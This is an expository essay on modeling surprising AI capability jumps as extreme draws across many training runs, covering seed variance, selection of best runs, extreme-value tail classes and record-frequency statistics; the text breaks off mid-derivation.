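# Modeling surprising capability jumps in AI as extreme draws across many training runs

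## The argument that a capability jump can be an extreme draw

A new AI model sometimes scores far higher on tests than the trend of earlier models would suggest. This may be partly because developers train many models, the results vary partly by chance, and the public mostly sees the best of them. The best of many results will occasionally be far above a typical one, just as the highest flood in a century is far above a typical year's. Extreme-value theory describes these largest outcomes, and record statistics describes how often a new largest outcome occurs. Whether either can help forecast AI progress depends on how developers train and choose their models.

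### Runs, recipes and seeds

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to improve the predictions. A training run is this procedure carried out once from start to finish, and it produces one model. The recipe is everything the developer chose deliberately: the architecture, the size, the data, the training stages and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (roughly, how far each step moves the weights).

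The recipe leaves the initial weights and the order of the data to chance. The computer generates these random choices from a number called a seed, so two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different models.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differ when only the random seed changes. They retrained five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size and the same hyperparameters, code and data. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the ten runs of each size, except for two outliers at the largest size, both from runs in which the prediction error had suddenly spiked. Individual answers varied more than accuracy did. On two of the tests, agreement between seeds settled at about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

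*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a small experiment, with 300-million-parameter models and five runs per condition, in which the final loss (the prediction error) varied by about the same amount whichever random choice changed. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. The paper notes that a small disturbance seems to be enough to produce most of the variation.

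Differences of this kind between runs that share a recipe are run-to-run variation. Evaluation noise comes from the test instead, for instance from its having only a few hundred questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that any comparison between recipe A and recipe B assumes that A would score the same if run twice. When the project behind it repeated one fine-tuning recipe (further training of an existing model) with new seeds, the variance from training was roughly twice the variance that error bars usually report.

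### Why the best model is a maximum

Developers take advantage of the variation between runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a final model as sampling many combinations of settings and seeds to get the strongest model possible. It recommends trying ten learning rates over a wide range, narrowing the range, and then running several seeds on the best few settings. In small experiments for *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), researchers did 120 runs on one synthetic task, across three types of model, several settings and five seeds, and reported the best run for each type.

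Selection also happens after training. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few providers could test many private variants there and publish only the best one. In its simulation, testing 20 variants privately raised the expected top score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release, and *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses that number as its reference case.

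The frontier is the best score that any run has reached so far. If each developer puts forward its best run and the public looks at the best of those, the public sees the maximum over all runs, which behaves differently from an average.

### The basic model

The simplest way to write this down treats the capability score of each run as a random draw:

*score = centre + spread × random term*

or *S* = *μ* + *σε* for short. The centre *μ* is the typical score of a serious run at a given date. It moves over time as developers use more computation or better recipes, and this movement is drift. The spread *σ* sets how widely runs scatter around the centre. The random term *ε* differs from run to run and averages zero.

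Suppose the centre is 60 points, the spread is 2, and *ε* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of ten independent runs then scores 63.1 on average. Three changes could each raise that average by about three points.

| What changes | Centre | Spread | Runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 2 | 10 | 63.1 |
| The centre moves up | 63 | 2 | 10 | 66.1 |
| The spread widens | 60 | 4 | 10 | 66.2 |
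| Developers take more draws | 60 | 2 | 500 | 66.1 |

Someone who sees only the top score cannot tell these cases apart, but they have different implications for later runs. If the centre has moved, the next ordinary run will probably be better too, and competitors with a similar recipe should catch up. If the spread has widened, the ordinary run is no better, but both failures and large successes are more common. If there were only more draws, the ordinary run is also no better, and gaining another three points will take far more runs than gaining the last three did.

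Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* when estimating what score a developer can expect from a given amount of training computation. The highest observed score rises with the number of models even if the distribution of scores stays the same, so a curve through the best scores would mix real progress with the effect of having more models to pick from. They fitted the 98th percentile instead.

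The random term can mean either the luck of the seed alone or everything about a run that an outside forecaster cannot see, including differences between the recipes that developers try at a given date. The distinction matters because a developer can repeat a good recipe, but if a high score came from a lucky seed, running the same recipe with another seed will most likely give a score closer to the centre. In either case, the developer still has the model and can copy the weights, sell access to them or use them as the starting point for further training, so even a capability that came from pure luck in one run can last.

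### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is surprising only relative to what someone expected. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written by the research group AI Impacts for a survey of sudden advances in the history of technology, provides a usable measure. It extends the earlier trend to the date of the new result and expresses the excess in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 brings 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts ten years as substantial and a hundred as large. By the same measure, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a 2007 advance in computer chess at a little over five years.

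A long pause followed by a catch-up does not count, because progress is compared with what the trend predicted for that date. A departure from the trend is also less interesting if the earlier data were sparse or scattered, because the trend line was not very reliable to begin with. AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for clear breaks from an established trend and leaves researchers to judge which breaks qualify.

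A forecast can replace the judgement with a number if it specifies the test, the date and a probability for each range of scores. A jump is then a record, meaning a draw that exceeds every earlier one, that lies well above the forecast. "Well above" can mean that the forecast probability of a score at least that high was below, say, 1 in 100.

Under this definition, whether a score counts as a jump depends on the forecast. In the example above, a single run would score 64 or higher only 2.3% of the time, but the best of ten runs would do so 21% of the time and the best of fifty 68%. A forecaster who treats every released model as a single ordinary run will therefore often be surprised by models that were the best of many.

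Scores can also jump without a jump in capability. Zhang and colleagues found a model, built on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, that scored 48% on a hard mathematics test. The next best model on the same base scored 8%. The outlier's name included the word "Benchmaxx". They did not establish the cause, but they note that isolated spikes like this can come from leaked questions or from tuning to the test. A probability model of training runs does not account for such cases, so a forecaster would have to remove them first.

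### The four premises

With these definitions the argument runs as follows.

1. Runs of one recipe differ materially in capability.
2. The frontier is the best of many sufficiently independent runs, and the number of runs grows in a known way.
3. The upper tail of the distribution, the part far above the centre where extreme draws come from, has a stable shape.
4. Forecasters can estimate that shape from the runs they observe.

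Conclusion: forecasters can state the frequency and size of future jumps as probabilities.

The step to the conclusion is short. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability that the random term of one run falls below *z*. The best of *n* independent runs stays below a score *x* only if every one of them does, so

P(best of *n* reaches *x*) = 1 − *F*((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)ⁿ

With the numbers used so far, a single run has a 0.13% chance of reaching 66 points. The chance that the best of several runs reaches 66 is 1.3% for ten runs, 13% for a hundred and 49% for five hundred, even though the technology is the same in each case.

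Premise 1 is that *σ* is large enough to matter. Premise 2 supplies *n* and justifies multiplying the probabilities, which produces the exponent. Premise 3 lets a forecaster apply *F* from past runs to future ones, and premise 4 is that *F* can be known. The argument doesn't help estimate the centre *μ*, which has to come from an ordinary trend forecast. Someone who accepts only the first two premises can still conclude that some jumps are partly luck, but this weaker claim doesn't provide the odds of a jump.

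### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 would fail if changing the seed moved scores very little compared with the jumps in question. The evidence is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, and the differences persisted when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied. But *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 from three seeds for a model of 3 billion parameters. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, but if it were about a quarter of a point and scores were normally distributed, the best of 500 runs would on average score less than one point above the mean, which is too little to count as a jump.

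The premise may be weaker for larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from different seeds and found that the predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. If that pattern continues up to frontier size, seed luck would have less effect on frontier models, where it matters most to the argument. The argument would then have to rely on the broad reading of the random term, with most of the variation coming from differences between recipes.

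Premise 2 might not hold. A developer might be able to afford only one full-size run, leaving nothing to select from at that scale, or it might merge runs instead of picking one. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the developers of the open model family OLMo 2 chose the 1-billion-parameter version from runs with several data orderings, but merged several such runs to make the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. A merged model is not the maximum of the runs that went into it, so its score need not follow the formula.

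Runs may also be too alike to count as independent draws. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated variants can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The noise in their calculation comes from the choice of test questions, so the figure does not carry over directly to luck in training. But the same logic applies, and the number that matters is the effective number of runs, meaning the number of independent draws that would give the same expected maximum.

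The words "in a known way" matter more than they seem to. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, considered a model in which each attempt at a record is a draw from a fixed distribution. With a constant rate of attempts, the model conflicts with the timing of actual records. Letting the rate grow can fix this, but they object that anyone free to choose both the rate and the tail of the distribution can reproduce any series of improvements. A model that flexible makes no predictions, so premise 2 needs a count of runs that comes from somewhere other than the records it is supposed to explain.

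Premise 3 requires the tail to be stable, which is a strong assumption in a field that changes its methods every year. Some abilities appear in only some runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of otherwise identical small models could split abruptly into a high and a low cluster once the models passed a minimum size. A forecaster who had fitted a tail just below that size would have missed the upper cluster. There is also some evidence of stability. On four of six benchmarks, the 98th percentile that Zhang and colleagues fitted to older open models still held for newer ones at the same level of computation, to within two percentage points of coverage. On hard mathematics, it kept rising. The 98th percentile is also not very far into the tail, so the shape beyond it could change without affecting their result.

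Premise 4 can be false even when the first three are true, because there may be too little data. Extreme observations are rare, and as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, the standard estimators use only the small part of the sample that bears on the tail. A hundred runs might contribute ten useful values. Studies of how capability grows with size usually plot a single run at each size, as Zhao and colleagues point out, which gives no information about the tail. Outsiders also see only the winners. In the setting that Yang and Chen analyse, the losing variants, their number and their correlation are all private. A developer that logged every run may therefore be able to make the forecast when almost no one else can.

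### Separate literatures

Little of this is new outside AI. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) uses extreme-value theory to study product development, where a company pays to test several designs and profits from the best. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) proves a theorem that links the maximum of many draws to their number and the shape of the distribution's tail, and uses it to explain how a growing stock of combinable ideas can sustain exponential growth. These problems have much the same structure as the one here, though neither paper is about training runs.

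AI research has mostly studied the parts of this argument separately. Research on seeds measures run-to-run variation, mostly in small models and seldom in frontier ones. Work on leaderboards corrects for selection, but mainly to judge whether rankings are fair. Erdil and Sevilla connect benchmark records with repeated sampling, as do Yin and Wang (2026) in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. Yin and Wang examined records in nine domains, including 10,439 algorithms on 385 AI tasks, and found more records than independent draws from a fixed distribution would produce. However, each entry in their AI data is a published algorithm, which may already be the best of many runs.

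No published work appears to combine all four premises for frontier models. Zhang and colleagues come closest, since they treat scores at a given level of computation as a distribution and forecast its upper end. But they chose to forecast a percentile rather than the maximum, partly to exclude the "one-off lucky run" that the argument is about.

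## How large the best of many runs should be

How far the best run lies above an ordinary one depends on the number of runs and on the shape of their distribution. It is easiest to count scores in spreads above the centre, so that *x* = 3 means three standard deviations above a typical run. With *F*(*x*) again the probability that a single run scores no higher than *x*, the earlier formula for the best of *n* independent runs becomes:

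P(best of *n* ≤ *x*) = *F*(*x*)ⁿ

Differentiating *F*(*x*)ⁿ gives the density of the best score, *n f*(*x*) *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *f* is the density for one run. The factor *n* is there because any of the *n* runs can be the best, and *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other *n* − 1 fall below *x*.

Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, estimate the typical size of the maximum as the level *m* that one run in *n* exceeds on average, which solves *n*(1 − *F*(*m*)) = 1. For a thousand runs with normally distributed scores, that level is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The best run exceeds it about 63% of the time, occasionally by a lot, so the best score averages slightly more, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

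### Normal draws

There is no exact general formula for that average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to calculate it and recommends numerical integration. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a short approximation, (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴, where *n* is any number of draws from 2 to 100 million. The last three columns of the table convert this average into benchmark points for three possible spreads.

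| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Points, if the spread is 0.1 | Points, if the spread is 1 | Points, if the spread is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 19.3 |

Each tenfold increase in runs raises the expected best result by less than the one before: 0.97 standard deviations, then 0.73, then 0.61. A developer would need about 50,000 runs to raise the expected best one standard deviation above that of a thousand runs.

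The spread matters much more than the number of runs. Increasing the number of runs from ten to ten thousand multiplies the expected gain by 2.5, the same as making the spread 2.5 times as wide. With a spread of a tenth of a point, the expected gain from ten thousand runs is less than half a point, while with a spread of five points, ten runs are enough for a newsworthy gain.

The best of many normal draws is also fairly predictable. By Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the best score is 0.59 times that of a single run when there are ten runs, 0.43 times when there are a hundred and 0.35 times when there are a thousand. The best of a thousand exceeds its own average by at least one single-run standard deviation only about 1% of the time. If the draws are normal, large surprises therefore come mostly from not knowing the centre, the spread or the number of runs.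 Luck alone can produce frequent large jumps only if the distribution has a heavier tail than the normal.

### Three kinds of tail

Capability scores may not be normally distributed, so it would help to know how maxima behave in general. For any fixed score *x* that a single run can exceed, the probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ that the best of *n* runs scores at most *x* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. To get an informative limit, one has to shift and rescale the maximum as *n* increases.

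The exponential distribution is the easiest case. A run exceeds *x* with probability e⁻ˣ, so the best of *n* stays below *x* with probability (1 − e⁻ˣ)ⁿ. Setting *x* = ln *n* + *z* turns this into (1 − e^(−*z*)/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−*z*)) as *n* grows. For large *n*, the best of *n* exponential draws is therefore approximately ln *n* plus a random amount whose distribution doesn't depend on *n*.

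The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem extends this result. Suppose that, after some shift and rescaling for each *n*, the distribution of the maximum approaches a limit that is not concentrated on a single value. Then the limit must be a generalized extreme value distribution:

*G*(*x*) = exp{−[1 + *ξ*(*x* − *a*)/*b*]^(−1/*ξ*)}

Here *a* sets the location, *b* the scale and *ξ* the shape, and the formula applies wherever the square bracket is positive. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(*x* − *a*)/*b*)), the limit from the exponential example. The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. There are three classes, depending on whether *ξ* is negative, zero or positive.

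If *ξ* is negative, scores have an upper limit and the maxima belong to the Weibull class. The best score gradually approaches that limit as the number of runs grows. For draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical best of *n* is 1 − 1/*n*.

If *ξ* is zero, the maxima belong to the Gumbel class. The usual distributions in this class, such as the exponential and the normal, have no ceiling, but their tails thin out faster than any power of the score.

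If *ξ* is positive, the tail follows a power law, and the maxima belong to the Fréchet class. The share of runs scoring above *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), where *α* = 1/*ξ*, and the best of *n* runs grows like *n*^(1/*α*). The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has *α* = 1. Its typical best of *n* is about *n*/π, so ten times as many runs give a best score about ten times as large.

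Some distributions have no such limit. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) gives the example of a tail that falls only as fast as 1/ln *x*, which is too heavy for any of the three classes. The theorem also assumes independent draws, but Pruszczyk and Schehr explain why the same classes still apply when correlation is weak. If only neighbouring draws are correlated, one can group the draws into blocks long enough that their best values are nearly independent. This does not work for a random walk, because each value starts from the last.

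*Extremes and Records* (2019) gives exact rules for how the maximum grows when draws already follow one of the three limiting distributions, as the best scores from large batches of runs might. Taking the best of ten batches instead of one multiplies a power-law maximum by 10^(1/*α*), which is 2.15 if *α* is 3. In the Gumbel class, it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, units of scale. If the scores have a ceiling, the gap between the maximum and the ceiling shrinks, and it shrinks to a tenth of its size if the scores of individual runs were spread evenly below the ceiling.

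The comparison is fairer if the distributions have the same mean and standard deviation. The next table gives the expected best result, in standard deviations above the mean, for uniform, normal and exponential distributions and a power law with *α* = 3.

| Runs | Even spread (bounded) | Normal | Exponential | Power law, *α* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
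| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

At ten runs, the shape of the tail hardly matters, and the power law gives a lower best score than the exponential. At ten thousand runs, the power law's best score is eighteen times as far above the mean as the even spread's. A forecaster who has the right mean and standard deviation could still be wrong about the frontier by a factor of several, and the error grows with the number of runs.

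The best run also tends to be further ahead of the second-best when the distribution of scores has a heavier tail. If scores are normally distributed, the expected lead among a thousand runs is about 0.3 standard deviations, by a formula from the statistician Harald Cramér that *Performance of PPM Multipath Synchronization in the Limit of Large Bandwidth* reproduces. If they are exponentially distributed, it is one standard deviation for any number of runs. With the power law in the table, the expected best score is 1.5 times the expected second-best, measured from the zero of the power law, again for any number of runs.

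### Scores above a threshold

Maxima use only one run from each batch and ignore the rest, even if several were very good. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, covers every run above a high threshold *u*. It holds for distributions whose maxima have one of the limits above. For a run that exceeds *u*, the chance that it does so by more than *y* is approximately

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*c*)^(−1/*ξ*)

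This is the generalized Pareto distribution. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*c*). The scale *c* depends on the threshold, but *ξ* is the same shape parameter as before, so someone who has the scores of every run can study the same tail with more data than someone who sees only the best of each batch.

If the threshold is the current frontier, the excess is the margin by which a new run beats it. With an exponential tail, the average margin is the same however high the frontier is. With a bounded tail, it eventually shrinks towards zero as the frontier nears the ceiling. With the power law in the table, the average margin is half the frontier's value, so it grows as the frontier rises.

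If scores follow a normal distribution, a run that beats the frontier does so by an average of 0.37 standard deviations when the frontier is two standard deviations above the centre, and 0.28 when it is three. In the earlier example, with a centre of 60 and a spread of 2, a run that beats 66 does so by only about 0.6 points on average.

Both theorems describe limits, and real samples may be some way from them. The normal distribution is well known for this. When Wadsworth and colleagues simulated 100,000 values from its upper half and fitted the standard models, the estimates of very rare levels were biased. Any attempt to fit a tail to training runs would have the same problem.

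### How the measuring scale changes the tail

The first table can give impossible results for scores near a ceiling. If the centre is 85% accuracy and the spread is 5 points, the expected best of ten thousand normally distributed runs is 104%. Scores near a ceiling cannot follow a normal distribution, at least when measured as percentages.

A common remedy is to use log-odds, which have no upper limit. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. But switching to them can also change the tail class. As an artificial example, suppose that the accuracies of different runs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The table gives the level that one run in *n* exceeds on average, in three ways.

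| Runs | Accuracy | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 999 |

Accuracy has a bounded tail, and the best accuracy barely rises after the first hundred runs. Log-odds have an exponential tail, and the best log-odds rise by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the number of runs. The odds have a power-law tail with *α* = 1, so ten times as many runs make the best odds about ten times as high. All three columns describe the same runs, so the type of tail depends on the unit used to measure capability.

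A ceiling on accuracy doesn't determine the extreme-value class either. If the log-odds of accuracy were normally distributed across runs, accuracy would still be capped at 100%, but the share of runs within a given distance of the cap would shrink faster than any power of that distance. The maxima would then belong to the Gumbel class.

The effect is important for measures of task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in the working time of skilled people, that the model completes half the time. Its method fits success rates to the logarithm of task length, so the horizon is exponential in the fitted ability. Suppose that every six points of an underlying score double the horizon, and that every three points halve the share of runs that get that far. Doubling the horizon then means passing two halvings, so only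 a quarter as many runs reach it. That is a power law with *α* = 2. More generally, if P(*S* > *s*) = e^(−*s*/*b*) and the horizon is *T* = e^(*kS*), then

P(*T* > *t*) = *t*^(−1/(*kb*))

An exponential tail in the score has become a power law in task length, although nothing about the models has changed.

If the score is normally distributed, its exponential is lognormal, and *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists both distributions in the Gumbel class. The best of many runs can still be far above a typical run on the exponential scale. If scores have a standard deviation of five points and the horizon doubles every six points, a run that scores as high as the expected best of ten thousand has a horizon about nine times the typical one.

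Oceanographers have the same difficulty with real data. Wadsworth and colleagues analysed 33 years of wave heights from the North Sea. Engineers who design offshore structures care about both wave height and drag force, which is proportional to height squared. For wave height, the fitted shape *ξ* was −0.12, which implies a maximum possible wave. For height squared, it was +0.11, which implies a power law and no maximum. The statistical uncertainty was too small to explain the difference in sign. The estimated height of a once-in-a-century wave was 14.7 metres from the fit to height and 16.3 metres from the fit to height squared, after taking the square root.

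This shouldn't happen in the limit, where the same paper proves that raising a variable to a power can change its class only if its tail was already a power law. But samples are finite, so even this mild change of scale altered the practical answer. An exponential rescaling, such as the one from score to task length, is stronger and can change the class even in the limit.

### What "extreme" can mean for capability

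An "extreme" capability may be an artefact of the benchmark's scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that ten points gained early on a benchmark may reflect a very different amount of real progress from ten points gained later, because the designer may have clustered the tasks around some level of difficulty. If equal steps on the scale don't represent equal steps in ability, it means little to say that one run was five times as far above average as another.

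A good reply is to use quantiles instead of distances. The 99th percentile is the score that 99% of runs fall below, and this stays true after any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. The best run also stays the best, and the chance that one of the next hundred runs will beat it is the same whether scores are measured in accuracy, log-odds or hours. If a jump is defined as a record to which the forecast gave less than a 1-in-100 chance, the same records therefore count as jumps in any of these units.

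Converting an average accuracy to odds does not give the average odds. In the artificial example, the expected best accuracy of ten runs is 90.9%, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, but the expected best odds are infinite because very rare runs have enormous odds. A median with a range of percentiles is therefore a safer forecast of the frontier than an expected value.

But the reply assumes that the forecaster knows the distribution out to the level in question. Beyond the observed runs, a forecaster has to extend a fitted curve, and the curve depends on the scale, which is why the two wave forecasts disagreed even in the same units. AI Impacts' measure in years of progress has the same problem. A straight line through past time horizons and a straight line through their logarithms predict different values for next year, so the same model could be decades ahead of one trend and exactly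 on the other.

Even a one-in-a-thousand run may be only a third of a point better than an ordinary one, which would not matter outside the laboratory. To say how much a rare draw matters, a forecaster needs a unit with practical meaning. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of measures such as time horizons, or how much faster people work with AI help, because they estimate real quantities directly. Predicting a power-law tail in task length would then make a substantive claim about how long a task the best run can do, even if the same runs looked unremarkable on a benchmark with a ceiling.

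## How often new records should fall

The tail of the score distribution strongly affects how high the best run scores, but it has much less effect on how often a new best run appears, and in the simplest case it has none.

Suppose that runs finish one after another and that each is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so exact ties never happen. The first run is a record by definition. The second is equally likely to be better or worse than the first, so it is a record with probability 1/2. After *n* runs, each of them is equally likely to be the best, including the latest, and therefore

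P(run *n* is a record) = 1/*n*

The expected number of records in *n* runs is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577

The formula gives an average of 2.9 records in ten runs, 5.2 in a hundred, 7.5 in a thousand and 14.4 in a million. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick found that even mathematicians guess much higher numbers for long sequences. Glick also counted record highs and lows in Vancouver's monthly precipitation over 65 years, reading each series both forwards and backwards. The average was 4.77 records per series, and the formula gives 4.76.

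Records are also independent of each other in this model, so a record on one draw doesn't change the chance of a record on the next. The count therefore usually stays fairly close to its average. The probability of ten or more records in a hundred draws is below 5%, and a count that high suggests that something changed during the series. Glick mentions a comparison by the statisticians F. G. Foster and A. Stuart, who found that records were much rarer in Oxford's annual rainfall than in British athletics. Athletes had been training harder over the years, and nothing similar was increasing the rainfall.

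### Why the shape drops out and the wait is infinite

If the *n*th run scores *x*, it is a record when the *n* − 1 earlier runs all scored less, which has probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over all possible scores gives ∫ *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ *f*(*x*) d*x*. Substituting *u* = *F*(*x*) turns the integral into ∫ *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* from 0 to 1, which is 1/*n* whatever *F* is. Only the order of the scores matters, so the choice of scale doesn't affect when records fall.

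Real scores have ties, because scores on a 200-question test move in steps of half a percentage point. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews how rounding hides records. With a power-law tail, rounding makes no difference in the long run. With an exponential tail, steps of a tenth of a standard deviation hide about 5% of records, and steps of a full standard deviation hide 37%. If scores have a ceiling, records eventually stop, because no run can beat the highest possible score.

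The wait for the next record has an odd property. After *n* runs, the next *m* runs bring no record only if the best of all *n* + *m* is among the first *n*, which has probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). The median wait is therefore about *n* more runs: after a hundred runs, there is an even chance of a new record by the two-hundredth. But the average wait is infinite. It equals the sum of the probabilities of still waiting after 0, 1, 2, … runs:

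1 + *n*/(*n* + 1) + *n*/(*n* + 2) + …

After *n* runs, the average wait for the next record is *n* times a harmonic series, which grows without limit. Very long waits are rare, but common enough to make the average infinite. According to Glick's figures, the median wait is 4 runs after the second record and 1,316 after the eighth, growing by a factor of nearly *e* (about 2.7) with each record.

Krug points out in *Records in a changing world* that this makes records predictable only in hindsight. On average, the previous record came about halfway between the start and the latest record, but the expected wait for the next one is infinite.

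### More runs every year

The 1/*n* rule counts runs, not years, and the number of runs per year may grow. The statistician M. C. K. Yang studied this case in 1975, with growing numbers of athletes in mind. Krug gives the argument in a few lines. Let *N*ₖ be the number of runs in period *k*. Every run so far is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the latest period sets a record is its share of all the runs:

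*N*ₙ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₙ)

If the number of runs grows by a factor *a* each period, the total number of runs to date is a geometric series, and the latest period's share of that total approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*.

When the number of runs doubles every year, the current year accounts for about half of all runs to date, so half of all years bring a new record. Growth of 10% a year gives a record in 9% of years, and tenfold growth in 90%. If the number of runs grows by a factor of *a* each year, the average wait for a new record is finite, at *a*/(*a* − 1) years. The *n*th run still has a 1/*n* chance of being a record, but the growing number of runs keeps the yearly rate steady. Someone deciding when to test models would therefore need to know whether a quoted record rate is per run or per year.

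Yang wanted to explain why Olympic records fell so often. The population grew by an estimated factor of about 1.08 between one Games and the next, which gives a record rate of 0.08/1.08, or 7.4% per Games. At that rate, an event would have a new record about once every 54 years. Actual records came much faster, and Yang concluded that population growth was not the main reason. The model could fail this test because its growth factor was not fitted to the records.

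### Better recipes every year

Rocco Ballerini and Sidney Resnick tried the obvious alternative, that athletes were getting better. In their model each period has one draw, and its score is a random term plus a steady drift:

*S*ₙ = *Y*ₙ + *cn*

Ballerini and Resnick proved that, with a linear upward trend, the record rate settles at a constant level above zero if the random term has a finite mean. In *Records in the presence of a linear trend* (1987), they also allowed the random terms to depend on each other, and illustrated the results with data from 400- and 800-metre races.

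The constant seldom has a simple formula, but it does for the Gumbel distribution, *F*(*y*) = exp(−e^(−*y*/*b*)), which has scale *b* and a standard deviation of about 1.28*b*. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, use the fact that shifting a Gumbel distribution is the same as raising it to a power:

*F*(*y* + *c*) = *F*(*y*)^(e^(−*c*/*b*))

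Suppose the current run lands *y* above its centre. Last period's centre was lower by *c*, so last period's run stays below the current one if it landed less than *y* + *c* above its own centre. By the formula, last period's run is as much of an obstacle as e^(−*c*/*b*) of a current run. A run from two periods ago counts as e^(−2*c*/*b*), and so on. The current run's share of this weighted total is its chance of being a record:

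1 / (1 + e^(−*c*/*b*) + e^(−2*c*/*b*) + …) = 1 − e^(−*c*/*b*)

If the centre of the distribution rises by *b* (about 0.78 standard deviations) each year, 63% of years have a new record. If it rises by a tenth of that, 9.5% do.

How much a trend raises the rate of new records depends on its size relative to the spread of results. Daily maximum temperatures at 202 European stations rose by about 0.015 standard deviations a year between 1975 and 2005, and Wergen reports that heat records became about 40% more frequent than in a stable climate. Annual global averages fluctuate far less than daily temperatures in one place, and they recently set records about 2,800% more often than they would in a stable climate. Similarly, a benchmark on which runs have similar scores could have frequent records even if progress is slow.

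The effect of drift also depends on the tail of the distribution. Franke and colleagues calculated how much a small drift *c* adds to the basic rate of 1/*n*. The addition is the same at every *n* for exponential draws, grows as a power of *n* when the random term has a ceiling, and shrinks as *n* grows when the tail follows a power law. In a heavy-tailed sequence, the current record may be so far above the centre that slow drift takes a long time to reach it.

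### Wider scatter

The spread can also grow while the centre stays fixed, for instance if developers try more varied recipes. Krug worked out how the expected number of records increases, assuming one draw per period and a spread that grows as a power of time, *n*^*g*.

| Tail | Expected number of records for large *n* |
|---|---|
| Power law with exponent *α* | (1 + *gα*) ln *n* |
| Exponential | (*g*/2)(ln *n*)² |
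| Bounded | a power of *n*; √*n* times a constant for an even spread |

The effect is strongest for distributions with the thinnest tails. If draws are spread evenly from zero up to a ceiling that rises in proportion to *n*, a thousand of them produce about 75 records on average, compared with 7.5 for a fixed ceiling, because higher scores become possible each period. With a power-law distribution, some early run may already have had a very high score, so the count still grows only as ln *n*. These are limits for long sequences, and Krug warns that the exponential formula becomes accurate only for enormous *n*.

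### Growth and drift together

AI developers may be increasing the number of runs and improving their recipes at the same time. For Gumbel draws, the two effects combine easily. Compared with the current period, a period *i* steps back had *a*^(−*i*) times as many runs, and each of them counts as e^(−*ic*/*b*) of a current one. The weights again form a geometric series, and the probability that a period brings a record tends to

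1 − 1/(*a* e^(*c*/*b*))

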